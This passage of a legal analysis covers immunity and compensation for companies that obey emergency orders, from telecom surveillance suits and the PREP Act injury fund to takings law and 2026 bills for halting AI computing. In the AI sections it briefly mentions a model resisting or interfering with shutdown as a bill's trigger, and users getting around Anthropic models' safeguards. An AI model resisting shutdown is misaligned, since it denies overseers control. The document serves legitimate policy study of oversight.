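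Elrod (2017), in *Alexander v. Verizon Wireless Services, L.L.C.*, nevertheless held that Verizon had acted in good faith and did not have to verify a certified form. She asked only whether its conduct was objectively reasonable, as appeals courts in Chicago and Denver had done. In her view, this test left customers a remedy without making companies too afraid of lawsuits to help in emergencies. Her reasoning is weakest on the telephone call, which should have made Verizon doubt that anyone was still in danger. Elrod answered that the situation could have changed before the detective returned the form. That was possible, but Verizon had little reason to think it had changed.

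Smith's and Elrod's tests differ when a company privately knows that a normal-looking order is invalid. Under Smith's test, this knowledge forfeits the defense. His rule is fairer to customers, but a lawyer who studies an order closely may write the memo that proves the company knew. Smith limited this problem by requiring actual knowledge, so a lawyer's doubts do not forfeit the defense. Elrod's test makes private beliefs irrelevant, although a judge could still ask what a reasonable company would have done with the same information.

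### The telephone companies after 2001

After the September 11, 2001, attacks, President George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency to intercept some international calls and emails without court orders. News reports in 2005 and 2006 revealed the program and alleged that telephone companies had helped, sometimes by handing over records of domestic calls. Customers filed dozens of suits. In the best known, *Hepting v. AT&T*, a retired technician described equipment in a San Francisco office that he believed was copying internet traffic for the agency.

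Federal law already gave companies a defense if they assisted with surveillance under a court order, or under a written certification from the Attorney General or certain other officials that the law required no warrant and the request met every statutory requirement. But the government claimed the subject was a state secret, so the companies could not reveal whether they had such a certification, or even whether they had helped. In July 2006 Judge Vaughn Walker refused to dismiss *Hepting*, concluding that no reasonable company could have believed the mass surveillance alleged in the suit was lawful.

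The FISA Amendments Act, which became law on July 10, 2008, required courts to dismiss a suit if the Attorney General certified any one of five things. Three involved formal documents: a court order, a statutory certification or a directive under surveillance law. The fourth was that the company had not provided the alleged help. The fifth, written for the pending suits, covered counterterrorism surveillance that the president had authorized between September 11, 2001, and January 17, 2007. For this ground, the company needed only a written request indicating that the president had authorized the activity and that someone had determined that it was lawful. A judge could reject the Attorney General's certification only if substantial evidence did not support it, and could examine the evidence in secret.

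The Senate Intelligence Committee read the government's letters to the companies and reported in 2007 that in all but one, the government attributed the finding of legality to the Attorney General. In the exception, which covered less than 60 days, it attributed the finding to the president's counsel. A company that compared this letter with the earlier ones would have seen the change. Under a test like Smith's, a court could have asked whether the company should have questioned it, but the 2008 law made that inquiry unnecessary.

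Walker dismissed the suits in June 2009 after the Attorney General filed his certification. On December 29, 2011, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court in San Francisco, upheld the law in *In re National Security Agency Telecommunications Records Litigation*. The customers had argued that Congress had let the Attorney General decide which suits survived and had denied customers a fair hearing. Judge Margaret McKeown held that the law gave the Attorney General adequate guidance and left judges a limited but real role. She noted that customers could still sue the government. One such suit continued for another decade and failed, largely because the evidence was secret.

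The companies had a fair complaint. They had responded to requests after a devastating attack, relying on written assurances that the requests were legal, and the government's secrecy then kept them from using those assurances in court. Supporters of the law also feared that companies would refuse to help in the next emergency.

The objection is that a company may be the only outsider that sees a secret order. Customers cannot challenge surveillance they do not know about, so if the company does not question the order, probably nobody will. According to a lawyer for Qwest's former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, the company refused to hand over call records because the government offered no warrant or other legal process. Qwest gained nothing from the 2008 law for its caution, while its competitors escaped claims that could have run to billions of dollars.

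Immunity granted after the fact can only change what companies expect next time. A company that counts on Congress to grant it immunity later has less reason to insist on the document the law requires, and officials have less reason to produce one. The effect is probably modest, because the companies spent more than two years in court while Congress argued about whether to help them, and few corporate lawyers would count on Congress to do so again. Immunity promised in advance and tied to a specific document is still better, because the company can demand the document before it acts. Congress took that approach for future cooperation. The lenient ground for immunity applies only to a period that has ended, and a company that helps today needs a court order, a certification or a directive to be protected.

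### One mistake under every standard

Suppose the Energy Secretary orders a utility to cut power immediately to a factory whose hacked equipment is destabilizing the grid. The order is valid and gives the factory's account number. An employee misreads one digit and disconnects a refrigerated warehouse instead, spoiling $300,000 of food. The warehouse's owner sues the utility for negligence.

Section 215A covers only violations of the Federal Power Act and environmental law, so it would not bar this claim. The comparison of fault standards therefore assumes that each in turn appears in a law that does cover customers' claims.

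- **No stated standard.** With the wording of section 707, the utility must show that the disconnection resulted from compliance. It would argue that it did so "indirectly", since nobody would have touched a switch without the order. The warehouse would reply that the order required nothing to happen to the warehouse, and that the utility had failed to comply by leaving the factory connected. The warehouse has the better argument, so this utility could well lose.
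- **Willful misconduct.** The utility wins easily. It had no wrongful purpose, and under the PREP Act's version spoiled food would not be a serious enough injury anyway.
- **Gross negligence.** One misread digit under time pressure is probably ordinary negligence, so the utility keeps its protection. Its position is weaker if it had no second check for a step that could endanger people. A drafter who copied section 215A would also need to change its requirement that the act be "necessary to comply", because disconnecting the warehouse was not.
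- **Good faith.** The utility honestly and reasonably believed that the order was valid, which is what the tests in *Sams* and *Alexander* examine. But it is awkward to claim "reliance on" an order that named someone else. IEEPA's phrase "in connection with the administration of" fits the mistake better, and would probably protect the utility unless a court decided that good faith also requires reasonable care.

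The standard that looks least protective might therefore help this utility more than a law that does not mention fault.

An Ohio family suffered a similar mistake. State agents investigating child pornography traced files to an internet address ending in .170 and subpoenaed Time Warner Cable for the subscriber's name. The company named a family whose address ended in .70, according to Justia's *Long v. Insight Commc'ns of Cent. Ohio, LLC* (2015). Agents searched the family's home before they discovered the error. The company later admitted that it had "run the wrong IP address" (Sixth Circuit, 2015).

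The court rejected the family's claim under the Stored Communications Act without relying on the good-faith defense. It held that a violation must be knowing, which means the company had to know the facts that made the disclosure unauthorized. Elrod disagreed with this reading in *Alexander*. She thought a company only has to know that it is giving a subscriber's records to the government, because otherwise the good-faith defense would have no purpose. On her reading, the cable company would have needed that defense and would have had to argue that looking up the wrong address was reasonable.

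The utility's position would change once the warehouse called to report the mistake. If the staff checked the account number and restored power within minutes, the error would still be an honest one. If they ignored the call until the next morning, the utility could hardly claim good faith for the hours after it, and a court could well find gross negligence. The utility would probably still be protected under the PREP Act's standard, because indifference to a customer does not amount to the wrongful purpose that standard requires.

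## Who bears the loss: compensation for companies, customers and the injured

If the utility that disconnected the wrong warehouse is immune, the warehouse's owner or its insurer bears the loss of $300,000 of spoiled food. Government compensation would shift that loss to taxpayers, and a surcharge on electricity bills would shift it to households that had nothing to do with the mistake.

Congress has allocated losses differently in each emergency law. Section 707 of the Defense Production Act protects companies from liability but provides no compensation. The PREP Act combines immunity with a compensation program for some of the injured, and section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets a regulator divide a power plant's costs. Where Congress has made no arrangement, whoever bears the loss can bring a claim under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay just compensation when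 it takes private property for public use. Courts have seldom found that an order merely requiring a business to stop is such a taking.

### No repayment for the makers of Agent Orange

Hercules and a smaller company, Wm. T. Thompson, made Agent Orange in the 1960s to a formula the military supplied. Thompson had at first declined to bid, and made the herbicide only after the government invoked the Defense Production Act. In 1965 Hercules learned that one ingredient was associated with health risks, and it changed its process to eliminate dioxin, the toxic contaminant. From 1966 its product contained no measurable dioxin.

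Veterans sued both companies anyway, along with the other manufacturers. The manufacturers settled in 1984 for $180 million, of which Hercules paid about $18.8 million and Thompson about $3.1 million. In hindsight the settlement looks like a mistake, because the trial judge later rejected the claims of veterans who had stayed out of it, ruling that the government contractor defense protected the manufacturers.

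In *Hercules v. United States*, the two companies asked the government to repay what they had spent on defending and settling the lawsuits. The Supreme Court (1996) refused by six votes to two. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the companies could recover only if the government had actually agreed to repay them, expressly or by its conduct. They offered three reasons to think it had:

- **The specifications.** When the government prescribes how to make something, it implicitly promises that a contractor who follows the instructions will be able to perform the contract. Rehnquist held that this promise does not extend to lawsuits by strangers years after delivery.
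- **The compulsion.** The companies argued that a government that forces a firm to produce must intend to cover the consequences. Rehnquist replied that federal law generally forbids officials to promise open-ended payments that Congress has not funded. Congress had also set up a separate procedure for granting indemnity.
- **Section 707.** The companies argued that its protection implied a promise to repay them if the protection failed. Rehnquist replied that the section provides immunity, not indemnity. He did not decide which claims the immunity bars.

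The Justice Department argued in its brief that section 707 creates no indemnity, however broadly a court reads it. If the department is also right that the section bars only claims by displaced customers, the Act gives no protection to a company that the government compels to make a dangerous product when that product injures someone.

Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, joined by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor. He thought that the compulsion, the detailed specifications and the government's knowledge of the dangers might together amount to an implied promise, and he would have let the companies try to prove it. He had the better argument on fairness, particularly for Thompson, which had not wanted the work. The majority's rule at least makes planning easy, because a company knows that it needs a written promise.

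A 1958 law, Public Law 85-804, lets defense-related agencies promise to indemnify companies in contracts that involve unusually hazardous risks. The company must ask before it signs, and an official with the necessary authority must agree. This does little for a company ordered to stop doing something, since it usually has no government contract that could include the promise.

### Campbell's costs and the Midwest's electricity bills

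A power plant that obeys an order under section 202(c) has a better chance of recovering its costs. If the parties affected by an order cannot agree on terms, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can set them, including the compensation one party owes another. The money comes from other participants in the electricity system and ultimately from their customers.

Consumers Energy's J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan is the largest test of this arrangement so far. According to the Department of Energy, Consumers announced in 2021 that it would retire the plant 15 years before the end of its design life, and had been preparing to close it since then. CMS Energy (2026), the parent company of Consumers, reported that complying with the emergency orders had cost $259 million by June 30, 2026, after subtracting $239 million in revenue from power sold through MISO, the regional grid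 operator. Those sales had therefore covered a little less than half of the cost, and the shortfall averaged about $640,000 a day. Walton reports that in November the owner put its spending at more than $300 million.

Consumers wants electricity customers across MISO's northern and central regions to pay the shortfall, because the department had declared an emergency across those regions. FERC accepted this principle in August 2025. But in March 2026 it rejected MISO's first attempt to write the charge into its tariff, which sets the rules and prices for MISO's market. MISO submitted a new version in April.

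The company has also had to ask FERC to approve the amount. The request by Consumers Energy (2026), filed on January 23, covers only the first order and includes the costs of two minority owners of one of the plant's units. It seeks $42 million after subtracting $78 million in revenue. Both the request and the new tariff were still awaiting approval in late July. By then, the company had been carrying some of these costs for more than a year. Each order also adds as much as $4 million in costs to persuade staff to stay at a plant that may close within months.

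Allnutt (2026) reports in *'Weekend at Bernie's' coal plant costs ratepayers $180 million* that Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, said in May that the orders had cost ratepayers $180 million. Ratepayers are set to bear the cost, as she said, but Consumers still needed FERC's approval to pass it on. If FERC approves, customers in Minnesota will help pay for a plant in another state, even though their own state government went to court so that it could close. Charging them is easier to defend in a heat wave, when everyone on the regional grid benefits from extra power, than in the second year of a dispute about whether the region needs the plant.

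Recovery is less certain now that the D.C. Circuit has vacated the first order. The environmental waiver survives such a ruling, but Congress did not add a similar clause on compensation. Opponents had already challenged FERC's August 2025 ruling in court, and that case was on hold until the court decided whether the emergency orders were valid. They can now argue that customers should not pay for an order the department had no power to issue. Consumers Energy can reply that it had to comply and had spent the money before the court ruled. That reply should carry weight with FERC, because a utility that could lose reimbursement if a court later vacated an order would have good reason to resist the next one, even in a genuine emergency.

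### Compensation without immunity: section 706 of the Communications Act

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. § 606), which gives the president emergency power over communications facilities, explicitly provides for payment. The president can order a facility to close, have its equipment removed, or put it under the use or control of a government department "upon just compensation to the owners." For radio stations, the president must first proclaim a war, a threat of war, a public disaster or another national emergency, or the need to preserve US neutrality. For wire facilities, such as telephone networks, the president must proclaim a war or threat of war involving the United States.

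The president determines the amount of compensation and certifies it to Congress, which must appropriate the money. An owner who thinks the amount is too low receives 75 percent of it and can sue for the rest. For example, if the president certifies $40 million for a network and its owner believes it is owed $60 million, the owner receives $30 million and sues for another $30 million. This gives the owner some cash during a lawsuit that may last years, but it also lets the government withhold a quarter of the sum it calculated itself, which pressures small companies to accept the first offer.

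The promise of compensation is less clear for orders to shut down, because the payment procedure refers only to compensation for "use or control". If the Army runs a telephone exchange, the owner plainly qualifies. But if the president has the exchange switched off, the government could argue that the procedure does not apply because nobody is using it. The owner of a wire facility has a reasonable answer, because the sentence on wire facilities lists closing among the president's powers before it mentions compensation. The sentence on radio stations ties compensation more closely to use and control.

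Section 706 also does little to protect the owner from customers' claims. It exempts a carrier from liability for giving priority to defense messages in wartime at the president's direction, but its provisions on closing a facility contain no such exemption. Section 707 of the Defense Production Act, by contrast, protects a company from customers' claims but provides no compensation.

### The customer's lost contract: *Omnia*

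A customer who loses a contract to an emergency order is in the weakest position to recover the loss. If the order came under the Defense Production Act, section 707 bars the claim against the supplier. Since 1923, *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* has usually barred the claim against the government.

Omnia held a contract to buy a large quantity of steel plate from the Allegheny Steel Company below the market price. In October 1917, before Allegheny had delivered any of it, the government requisitioned all the steel plate the company would produce in 1918. It told Allegheny not to fill Omnia's order and threatened to take over the whole plant if the company tried. Omnia sued the United States for its lost profit.

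Justice George Sutherland, writing for the Supreme Court, accepted that a contract is property and that the government must pay if it takes one. But he held that the government had taken the steel, not the contract, because it had not taken over Omnia's right to buy plate at the agreed price. The requisition had made the contract impossible to perform, and Omnia's loss was only a consequence of that. Sutherland pointed out that wartime measures destroy the value of many contracts, and that the government could not compensate everyone affected.

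The distinction can seem artificial to the customer, who loses the same money either way. The Court limited it in 1931, in *International Paper Co. v. United States*. A paper mill at Niagara Falls had a right to draw water from a power company's canal. During the First World War the government requisitioned all the electricity the power company could generate, and the mill lost its water for most of 1918. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes held that the government had taken the mill's water and had to pay for it. The mill owned a right to the water itself, while Omnia had only a promise of steel that nobody had yet made. By the same reasoning, if the government occupies a warehouse, a customer who leases it has a better claim than one to whom the warehouse company has only promised space.

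There is a practical case for leaving most of these losses with customers. An airline can negotiate a discount for late delivery, lease other aircraft or insure against the delay, and a scheme to compensate every buyer in a disrupted supply chain would be very expensive to run. The argument is weaker for a small firm with one supplier, but neither section 707 nor *Omnia* treats such a firm differently.

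### The injured person: a fund that seldom pays

The PREP Act, which bars nearly all claims for loss from emergency medical products, also created the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program. Applicants do not have to prove that anyone was at fault. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), part of the federal health department, runs the program.

The program covers only death and serious physical injury, which generally means an injury that warrants hospital care or causes a significant loss of function. The applicant must also show that the product directly caused the injury. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) describes the required proof as "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence", and adds that falling ill soon after a dose is not enough by itself. For a few products, such as pandemic flu vaccines, an official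 table lists injuries that the program presumes the product caused. COVID-19 products have no such table, according to *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), an overview by the health policy research group KFF.

An applicant has one year to file. The year normally starts when the injured person receives the product, not when symptoms appear or a doctor identifies the cause, so the deadline can pass before the person has a diagnosis.

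Successful applicants can recover medical expenses that insurance and other programs do not cover, along with part of their lost income, normally two-thirds, or three-quarters if they have dependents, up to $50,000 a year. Unless the person is totally and permanently disabled, lifetime income payments cannot exceed the program's standard death benefit, which follows the one for public safety officers killed on duty. One recent death payment was $370,376, according to *Another C19 vax death compensated by CICP* (thevaccinecourt, 2026), from a newsletter that follows the program's data. The program does not pay for pain and suffering or lawyers' fees. Agency staff decide claims without a hearing, and applicants who lose can ask the agency to reconsider but cannot appeal to a court.

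HRSA reported these results for all claims since the 2010 fiscal year, as of June 1, 2026:

| Stage or outcome | Claims |
|---|---|
| Filed | 14,760 |
| Awaiting a decision | 6,756 |
| Decided | 8,004 |
| Found eligible | 149 |
| Paid | 90 |
| Denied: medical records not submitted | 3,081 |
| Denied: missed the deadline | 2,673 |
| Denied: injury or its cause not proved | 1,682 |
| Denied: product not covered or not specified | 419 |

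The program has found fewer than 2 percent of the decided claims eligible. That rate alone does not prove that the program is unfair, because anyone can file a claim, and many people fall ill after a vaccination for other reasons. Almost three-quarters of the denials were for missing records or late filing, and only about a fifth followed a finding that the applicant had not proved a covered injury. Some people with missing records may have dropped weak claims. But these figures do not show how many injured people the program has turned away, because it never decided whether the applicant had a covered injury in most of the claims it denied.

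Most payments have been small. KFF counted 81 payments totaling more than $13 million through early 2026, 60 of them for less than $10,000. Three large payments, the largest $5.9 million, made up about three-quarters of the money. The ordinary federal program for routine vaccines has found 48 percent of its decided petitions eligible. It has a separate fund financed by a tax on each dose, usually covers lawyers' fees even for people who lose, and allows appeals to the courts. The comparison is imperfect because the ordinary program includes many shoulder injuries that are easy to link to an injection. Still, the ordinary program shows that Congress can protect manufacturers without making compensation this hard to get.

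The program now decides claims faster but finds a smaller share of them eligible. By June 2024 it had decided 3,483 claims and found 92 eligible, according to *COVID-19*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. Over the next two years it decided about 4,500 more and found only 57 more eligible. According to CIDRAP's *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program*, the health department proposed a table in July 2026 of injuries presumed to result from COVID-19 vaccines and treatments, which would help people whose condition is listed. Under the program's existing rules, a new table also gives those people another year to file, which could help some of the 2,633 people whose COVID-19 claims the program rejected as late.

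People injured by a product made under the Defense Production Act have no similar fund unless the PREP Act also covers the product. A plant's neighbors have no fund under Section 202(c) either, but they need one less because the environmental waiver leaves their tort claims intact.

### When an order to stop is a taking

In October 1942 the War Production Board, which controlled American industry during the Second World War, ordered gold mines that it considered nonessential to close. The war effort did not need gold, and the board wanted the mines' equipment and skilled workers for copper and other metals. The owners kept their mines and could do the maintenance needed to preserve them, but could not dig. The order lasted until mid-1945. Several owners sued for compensation, and the Court of Claims, a specialized federal court, ruled for some of them.

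The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). Justice Harold Burton emphasized that the government had regulated what the owners did with their own property and had not occupied the mines, used them or taken possession of any equipment. He acknowledged that a regulation can go so far that the government must pay for it, but found that this one had not. The restriction was temporary, and the Court was reluctant to compensate people for lost income when the war had imposed far greater burdens on others.

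The Supreme Court reached the opposite result in another wartime mining case, *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951). In 1943 the government had seized coal mines across the country to prevent a strike, leaving the existing managers in charge but working for the government. The Court held that this was a taking and that the government had to bear operating losses it had caused. Pewee therefore received compensation for a mine that kept running under federal control, unlike the owner in the other case, whose mine earned nothing for more than two years.

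Justice John Marshall Harlan, dissenting in *Central Eureka*, argued that the closure had the same practical effect on the owners as a seizure. The board closed the mines largely to push their workers into other mines, so in his view the government had got what it wanted from the property without paying. This is a strong argument, and it applies to any order that shuts down a business to free its resources for someone else. It is less persuasive if the business itself is the danger, because the law has never required the government to pay an owner to stop harming others.

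Later decisions have replaced Burton's appeal to wartime sacrifice with a more structured test. When a rule restricts the use of property without occupying it, courts normally weigh the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Courts reached similar results on pandemic closures. In *Golden Glow Tanning Salon v. City of Columbus* (2022), the federal appeals court in New Orleans rejected a taking claim from a Mississippi salon that the city had closed for several weeks. A company that has to stop for days or weeks can therefore expect no compensation under the Fifth Amendment. A closure lasting years gives it a stronger claim, though it could still lose.

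### The eviction ban: *Darby* and its limits

*Darby Development Co. v. United States* has made takings claims more promising for owners harmed by an invalid order. In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) temporarily stopped landlords across the country from evicting many tenants who could not pay their rent. The Supreme Court ended the ban in August 2021 because the CDC had exceeded its powers under the statute. A group of landlords sought compensation for the period the ban was in force.

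The trial court dismissed the landlords' case because the Supreme Court had already held that the CDC lacked authority for the eviction ban. *Federal Circuit Denies Rehearing in Takings Case on Eviction Moratorium*, a note by the law firm Jenner & Block, explains that the trial court accepted the government's argument that only an authorized act can be a taking. Under that reasoning, the government would have owed less because it had acted unlawfully.

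On August 7, 2024, the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears most claims for money against the United States, revived the case over one judge's dissent. The court distinguished unlawful acts from unauthorized ones. An agency's act can count as authorized for this purpose if officials were doing the agency's ordinary work and trying in good faith to apply a statute, even if they misread it. Congress had given the CDC the job of controlling disease, and the CDC issued the ban as part of that job. An act would not count as authorized if an official defied an express prohibition or acted entirely outside the agency's work.

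A respectable argument against this ruling is that the Constitution gives Congress control over federal spending, and an agency that misreads its powers can now create large debts that Congress never approved. The landlords answer that somebody has to pay for the agency's mistake, and that the people who obeyed the agency are the last who should. In *Little*, Chief Justice Marshall also thought at first that the government should bear the loss.

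The Federal Circuit also held that the landlords had described a physical taking, for which the government must pay without any weighing of factors. It relied on *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Supreme Court found a taking because California required farms to admit union organizers. The CDC's ban likewise forced landlords to let other people stay on their property. The federal appeals court in San Francisco reached the opposite result in a case about a Los Angeles eviction ban, following an older decision that treats limits on a landlord's dealings with tenants it has invited in as regulation rather than a physical taking. Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Won’t Be Taking on This Takings Case* reports that the Supreme Court declined to review that case. The disagreement matters less for federal orders than for local ones, because large takings claims against the United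 States go to the Federal Circuit wherever the property is.

The full Federal Circuit refused to rehear *Darby* on June 6, 2025. The government then considered going to the Supreme Court, and the Solicitor General asked for a deadline of November 3 in an *Application for a Further Extension of Time* (2025). *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry’s Moratorium Lawsuit Win* (Poist, 2025), an account from a landlords' association, reports that the government let the matter drop. Poist describes the case as heading to financial recovery, which is somewhat optimistic because the Federal Circuit ruled only that the landlords' allegations, if true, amount to a taking. The landlords still have to prove the facts and the value of what they lost.

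For a company that has to stop work, *Darby*'s ruling on authority helps a great deal, because the government can no longer defeat a takings claim on the ground that its own order was invalid. The ruling on physical takings hardly helps. The landlords in *Darby* had people living in apartments they wanted back, while the gold mine owners in *Central Eureka* had only empty tunnels. An order that idles a factory is more like the one in *Central Eureka*, which remains the closest precedent. If the government ordered the factory to stop its own work and then moved in to make something else, the owner would have a claim like Pewee Coal's.

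## What current law and the 2026 bills offer a company that halts AI computing

Many AI developers train and run their models on data center capacity rented from companies called compute providers. A halt order is an emergency order to stop an AI workload or cut off its computing power. Congress has not passed a statute for such orders, so officials who wanted to issue one in December 2026 would have to adapt a law written for another purpose. The provider's protection would depend on which law they chose.

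A halt would hurt people who have nothing to do with the emergency. The developer would lose machine time it has paid for. Businesses that rely on the model would lose their own services, and a hospital patient might be harmed if a scheduling system stopped overnight. Other customers could go offline if the provider could not isolate the workload. The provider's contracts probably limit most of the resulting legal claims, but the patient has no contract with the provider.

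### Stopping a workload under the Defense Production Act

The president's power to allocate services and facilities under the Defense Production Act is the closest thing in current law to a general power to halt computing. The allocation regulations let an agency direct a company to stop or reduce production, or forbid it to use particular services or facilities. If the Army urgently needed AI chips, the Commerce Department could plausibly order a data center to suspend a commercial training run and give the Army the capacity. The War Production Board closed the gold mines in 1942 for a similar reason.

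An order is harder to justify when the workload itself is the danger. Title I of the Act exists to get resources to the national defense, and here the government would not want to use the chips. Officials would answer that the Act defines national defense to include protecting critical infrastructure, so it covers stopping a model that is attacking the power grid. That is a fair reading of the text, but the D.C. Circuit looked beyond broad wording in the Michigan power plant case, and a judge who did the same would notice that the provisions around the allocation power concern supply. In 2023 President Biden used the Act to make developers report large training runs, but he relied on its power to collect information and did not claim that he could stop a run.

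If the order came under the Act, section 707 would protect the provider from claims by customers who lost their computing time, even if a court later struck the order down. But an order to stop a dangerous model might be so far outside Title I that a court would not regard it as "issued pursuant to" the Act. The provider would then lose the protection because of a mistake it had no time to check. The patient's claim raises a separate open question, whether section 707 covers physical injuries.

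### Foreign workloads under IEEPA

IEEPA, the law behind many asset freezes, applies to a narrower set of workloads. It requires a threat that comes at least substantially from abroad and property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. A training run that a foreign company pays for on American servers fits this description well. In January 2021 President Trump directed the Commerce Department to write cloud computing rules under IEEPA. The rules the department proposed in January 2024 would have let it bar providers from serving particular foreign customers.

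IEEPA is much harder to apply to an American developer's model on American machines. Officials could look for a foreign interest, such as an overseas investor or customer, but they would still need a foreign threat. The president also cannot use IEEPA to restrict the exchange of information or informational materials. In 2020 federal judges relied on that limit when they blocked Trump's restrictions on the video app TikTok. A developer could argue that a model's answers are informational materials too. The argument is weaker for a training run, which has not yet produced answers for anyone.

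When a provider cuts off a foreign customer under an IEEPA order, the order has a solid legal basis, and IEEPA's good-faith clause gives the provider strong, broad protection from liability. The provider cannot count on either if the order concerns a domestic model.

### Export controls and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models

The government has already used export controls to force an AI company to take models offline. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary framework for national security assessments of advanced models and ruled out mandatory licensing before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the resulting arrangement as licensing in practice. Anthropic restored the models on July 1.

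The department acted through an "is-informed" letter, which notifies one company that it needs a license for exports that would not otherwise require one. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the letter covered Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and came after researchers discovered that users could get around the models' safeguards. Mills calls the letter the first direct use of export controls on model weights, the numerical values a model learns in training. A January 2025 rule would have controlled some weights, but the department abandoned it before companies had to comply.

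An export license requirement forbids a company to send controlled technology abroad, or release it to foreign nationals in the United States, without a government license. It does not order the company to shut a model down, but a developer with users in many countries and foreign engineers may be unable to comply quickly without taking the model offline for everyone. An American customer could then argue that the letter never required the developer to cut off Americans. It is also debatable whether letting someone use a model over the internet counts as an export, since the weights stay on the company's servers.

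Anthropic appears to have had little statutory protection against such a claim. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorizes these controls, does not seem to contain a counterpart to section 707 or to IEEPA's good-faith clause. An earlier export statute lapsed in 2001, and presidents kept the controls in force under IEEPA until 2018, so companies that obeyed them during those years could invoke IEEPA's clause. The export regulations still cite IEEPA among their sources of authority, so a company could argue that the clause still applies, but that argument would be weak if the 2018 law was the real basis for the letter.

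Anthropic would have had to rely mainly on its terms of service and on section 264 of the Restatement, the general contract excuse for government orders, to defend against claims by customers. Preemption would help against a state-law claim only to the extent that the letter required the cutoff. These defenses may well have been enough for the 19 days the models were unavailable. They would protect a compute provider much less against a claim by an injured person.

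The letter went to a developer, so a cloud company that sold access to the same models would have had to decide for itself whether to stop. Export rules forbid anyone to deal in an item when they know a violation has occurred or is about to occur. That gives a company good reason to stop, but it does not protect one that stops unnecessarily.

Conner reports that OpenAI, by contrast, initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. In *Eastern*, the court treated a request backed by a credible threat as an order, and a government that can send a letter like the one Anthropic received can make such a threat. But the court was interpreting section 707, and its reasoning does not help a company with no similar statute to invoke. OpenAI's legal risk was probably small, because delaying a new model seldom breaks a promise. The risk is greater for a provider that agrees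 to switch off a model that customers already use.

### Two bills from July 2026

On July 23, 2026, House members introduced two bills that would give officials explicit power to halt AI. The first, by Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The second is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led a group of six sponsors from both parties, according to Jay Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

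| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| When | After an incident, such as a model resisting shutdown, or unintended conduct that kills 10 people or causes $100 million in damage | When a model poses a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in ways the bill lists |
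| What it can stop | Operation of a model and access to it | Development, deployment and internal use |
| How long it lasts | No stated limit | 45 days at most for a provisional order; 90 days for a final order, renewable |
| Largest civil penalty for defiance | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day |
| Criminal penalty | None | Up to 10 years in prison for willful violations |
| Protection from others' claims for obeying | None | None |

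The Kill Switch Act would not clearly apply to a company that only rents out machines. The Secretary could give orders to a "covered entity", defined as one that operates an advanced AI system or a product that includes one, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earns at least $500 million a year from it. A cloud company that sells access to a developer's model could qualify, but one that leases bare servers to the developer probably does not operate the AI system or offer it to anyone.

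One of the incidents that would trigger the Secretary's power is a model interfering with a shutdown instruction. If the developer's own controls had failed, the government would want the data center to cut the electricity, but the Secretary might have no authority to order it. The bill directs the Secretary to update the definition of a covered entity by rule, so the department could try to close this gap without returning to Congress.

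The FRONTIER Act would reach further. An order under section 8 would bind the developer, its affiliates, their successors, and anyone else who, "with actual notice of the order, acts in concert or participation" with them in the suspended activity. The wording closely follows the federal rule on who must obey a court's injunction, although that rule requires "active" concert. Judges have applied the rule to internet infrastructure. In 2015 a federal judge in New York held that an order against the operators of a copycat version of the music site Grooveshark also bound CloudFlare, which had kept delivering the site's traffic after learning of the order.

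By the same reasoning, a compute provider that knew of a section 8 order and kept running the suspended workload would violate it. The Secretary serves the order on the developer, so the provider might first hear of it from a news report or a customer's email and have to act on limited information. The order would normally extend to modified versions of the named model and to later models trained largely on its outputs, but a provider often cannot tell whether a model on its machines descends from another one. Since the penalty for missing a covered model is so large, the safest course would be to disconnect every workload that might be covered. The owners of workloads that the order did not cover could then sue.

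### Penalties for refusing and immunity for auditors

The Kill Switch Act mentions good faith once, as a factor in setting fines. A company that honestly tried to comply might therefore pay a smaller fine, but this would not affect its customers' claims. Another clause excuses minor violations that a company corrects within 30 days, but only violations of the bill itself.

The bill could also create new conflicts. A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the records of how the system ran. If those records include customer prompts that the company had promised to delete, it would have to violate the order or break the promise. Asking the Secretary to reconsider would not suspend the order. The company could go to the federal appeals court in Washington, but it would have to obey or risk the daily fine until the court acted.

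Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act is much more detailed. It covers findings, hearings, renewals, publication, notice to Congress and penalties, but it includes no immunity, defense, indemnity or compensation for those who obey. Section 9, on state law, does not provide these protections either. It would stop states from imposing certain transparency, auditing and reporting duties on AI developers, but it preserves generally applicable laws, which would include contract and negligence law. A company could still rely on ordinary preemption where a valid order left it no choice.

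The bill's procedural protections are mostly for the developer. The developer can ask for a hearing within 10 days of a provisional order and apply to have an order lifted, but the bill gives a compute provider neither right. Nobody can ask a court to block a provisional order before the Secretary issues a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A company accused of defying a final order cannot argue in the penalty case that the order was invalid.

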